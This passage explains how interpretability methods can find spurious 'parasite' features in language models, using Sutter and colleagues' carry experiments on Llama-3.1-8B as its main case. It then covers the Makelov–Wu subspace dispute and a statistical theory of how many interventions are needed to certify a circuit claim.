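Carrying in addition seems to be such a case. A benchmark of interpretability methods included the hypothesis that a language model represents the carry when it adds two-digit numbers, and Sutter and colleagues looked for this representation in Llama-3.1-8B. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry, but 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If the model uses a carry variable, copying it from the second problem into the first should change 91 to 81.

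Rotations could not do this reliably. A slightly more flexible map worked well. It rotates the activity and then applies a general linear map to just two of the resulting coordinates.

A variation on the earlier example shows how a model could pass the causal test even if it never carries. In this version, the first number is 3 for problems that need a carry and −3 for those that don't. The second number is normally 0, but the model's answer rises by ten if this number exceeds 1 and falls by ten if it drops below −1. The base 27 + 64 has activity (3, 0) and the source 18 + 11 has (−3, 0). Swapping the source's value along the diagonal into the base gives (0, −3), so the answer falls from 91 to 81. The opposite swap raises 29 to 39, and a swap between two problems of the same kind changes nothing. All these results agree with the column algorithm. The model's ordinary answers also agree with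 it, because both add correctly.

In the real model, Sutter and colleagues moved the activity to many points in the two-dimensional plane the map had found, and recorded how the answer changed. The two kinds of problem formed separate clusters, but both lay in a central region where the answer stayed the same. The direction that changed the answer by ten was at right angles to the direction that separated the clusters. They also made this kind of plot for the grammatical number of a subject, a feature the model does use. In that plot, sentences with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

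They also removed the whole plane from the model's activity. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1%. They acknowledge that a model can compensate for a deletion, so the small drop is not conclusive.

In a further, more convincing experiment, maps were trained to make the supposed carry change the answer by amounts other than ten. This worked for every amount from 1 to 9, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. In column addition, a carry is always worth ten. If training can just as easily find a carry worth seven, finding one worth ten is little evidence of how the model adds.

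This doesn't prove that Llama has no carry, because it could store one in a non-linear way. But the other evidence about how Llama adds, which comes from hidden units that track a sum at several periods, can be explained without a carry.

Testing on new inputs may fail to expose a parasite feature. Sutter and colleagues also had Llama judge the sentiment of sentences such as "The meal was awful and unpleasant", and trained a map to make the judgement depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment. When they tested the map on nouns and adjectives they hadn't used in training, swapping the topic still made the intended judgement, on average, 37 times more probable relative to the other one. Unlike the map that had memorised names, this map had captured something general about the model's activity, but not a step that the model uses to judge sentiment.

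### An earlier dispute about subspaces

Sutter and colleagues' work continues an argument between two earlier papers, both co-authored by Atticus Geiger. Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" that also combines two directions. The first separates the inputs but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it doesn't vary between inputs, but changing it would change the output. They argued that a swap combining the two misrepresents how the network works, because it relies on a direction that the rest of the network doesn't use.

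Wu and colleagues replied that relying on an ignored direction is not a fault in itself. Suppose a network stores a feature as (−1, −1) or (1, 1), and later layers read only the second number. The feature lies along the diagonal, so half of it is in a direction the later layers ignore, but swapping along the diagonal is still a good way to change the feature.

The illusion uses the same diagonal, but the inputs produce activity such as (−3, 0) and (3, 0), so the second number never varies until an experimenter intervenes. The difference is in the network's normal activity, so looking only at which directions later layers ignore won't reveal it.

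Parasite features extend the problem to cases where the network may use both directions, but for unrelated purposes. In the grammar example, the verb direction is active in ordinary sentences with plural subjects, so the activity after a swap can look normal. A researcher who checks only for unusual activity may miss the problem.

According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argued that their explanations remain useful for prediction and control. This defence is fair if the aim is to steer a model, since the swap does change the output. But it doesn't support a claim about the steps the model takes when nobody intervenes.

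### What a limited number of interventions can certify

Researchers can also run only a limited number of swaps. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked out how many interventions a claim about a mechanism requires. They consider a rule that lets a researcher stop at any point and declare the claim true, with a probability of at most α of doing so when it is false. They then compare the true mechanism with every mechanism that would make the claim false. The information distance D* is the average evidence a single trial gives against whichever of these alternatives is hardest to distinguish from the true mechanism, when the researcher chooses experiments as well as possible.

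If D* is zero, no number of trials can distinguish the two systems. This is true of the two adding machines if a researcher can only enter problems and read answers. He and colleagues constructed a similar pair, a recurrent network and a chain with no feedback, whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities at a chosen delay. When one internal unit was recorded, about 17 trials were enough to favour the right network by 20 to 1.

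If D* is positive, a rule that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually must use at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials on average. Suppose the claim is that swapping a certain set of components gives the predicted answer more than 90% of the time, and that the true rate is p. Then

D* = p log(p / 0.9) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / 0.1).

With α = 0.05, the test requires at least about 180 swaps if the true rate is 95% and about 5,200 if it is 91%. The minimum rises roughly with the inverse square of the distance between the true rate and the threshold. In He and colleagues' trials with recurrent networks and language models, the actual number of swaps was 3.5 to 19 times the minimum.

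Many researchers instead estimate a circuit's accuracy on a fixed batch of prompts and report whether it exceeds the threshold. He and colleagues tested this practice on claims that were false by half a percentage point. The claims passed 38% of the time with 100 prompts and still passed 16% of the time with 2,000. This happens partly because researchers pick the best of many candidate circuits, and at least one is likely to do well by luck.

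The researchers then used the theory to compare networks with the same behaviour. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether a string contained an odd number of 1s, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. In each network, they looked for the smallest set of units that carried this information. A set qualified if copying its units' values from another string gave the predicted answer more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four, so networks with perfect accuracy can differ even in the size of the circuit.

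They also tested seven larger language models, with up to 7.6 billion weights, on three tasks: indirect object identification, recalling a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. Each claim was that some set of attention heads, of at most a given size, was enough to carry the answer. They certified 220 of 223 such claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. For 89% of the claims, the number of interventions fell within the range they had predicted before the test.

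Showing that no smaller set would work takes much more computation, because it requires ruling out every smaller set. Testing all pairs of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. When the researchers had shown both that a set worked and that no smaller one did, they could state the exact size of the smallest set. Three models from one family recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but one needed exactly two heads and the other two needed exactly three.

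Certifying a circuit establishes how many attention heads are enough to carry an answer, but not what those heads compute. Suppose that copying the activations of two heads from a question about France into a question about Japan makes a model answer "Paris". The heads might have looked up the capital, or they might have passed on an answer that earlier layers had already computed, and the circuit would receive the same certificate in either case.

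He and colleagues point out that their method works equally well for features learned by a search. Researchers could therefore use it to certify that the carry swap in Llama gives the predicted answer more than 90% of the time, and the certificate would be correct even if the feature were a parasite. To certify that Llama carries, they would first have to say which mechanisms count as not carrying, which depends on the alignment maps they allow.
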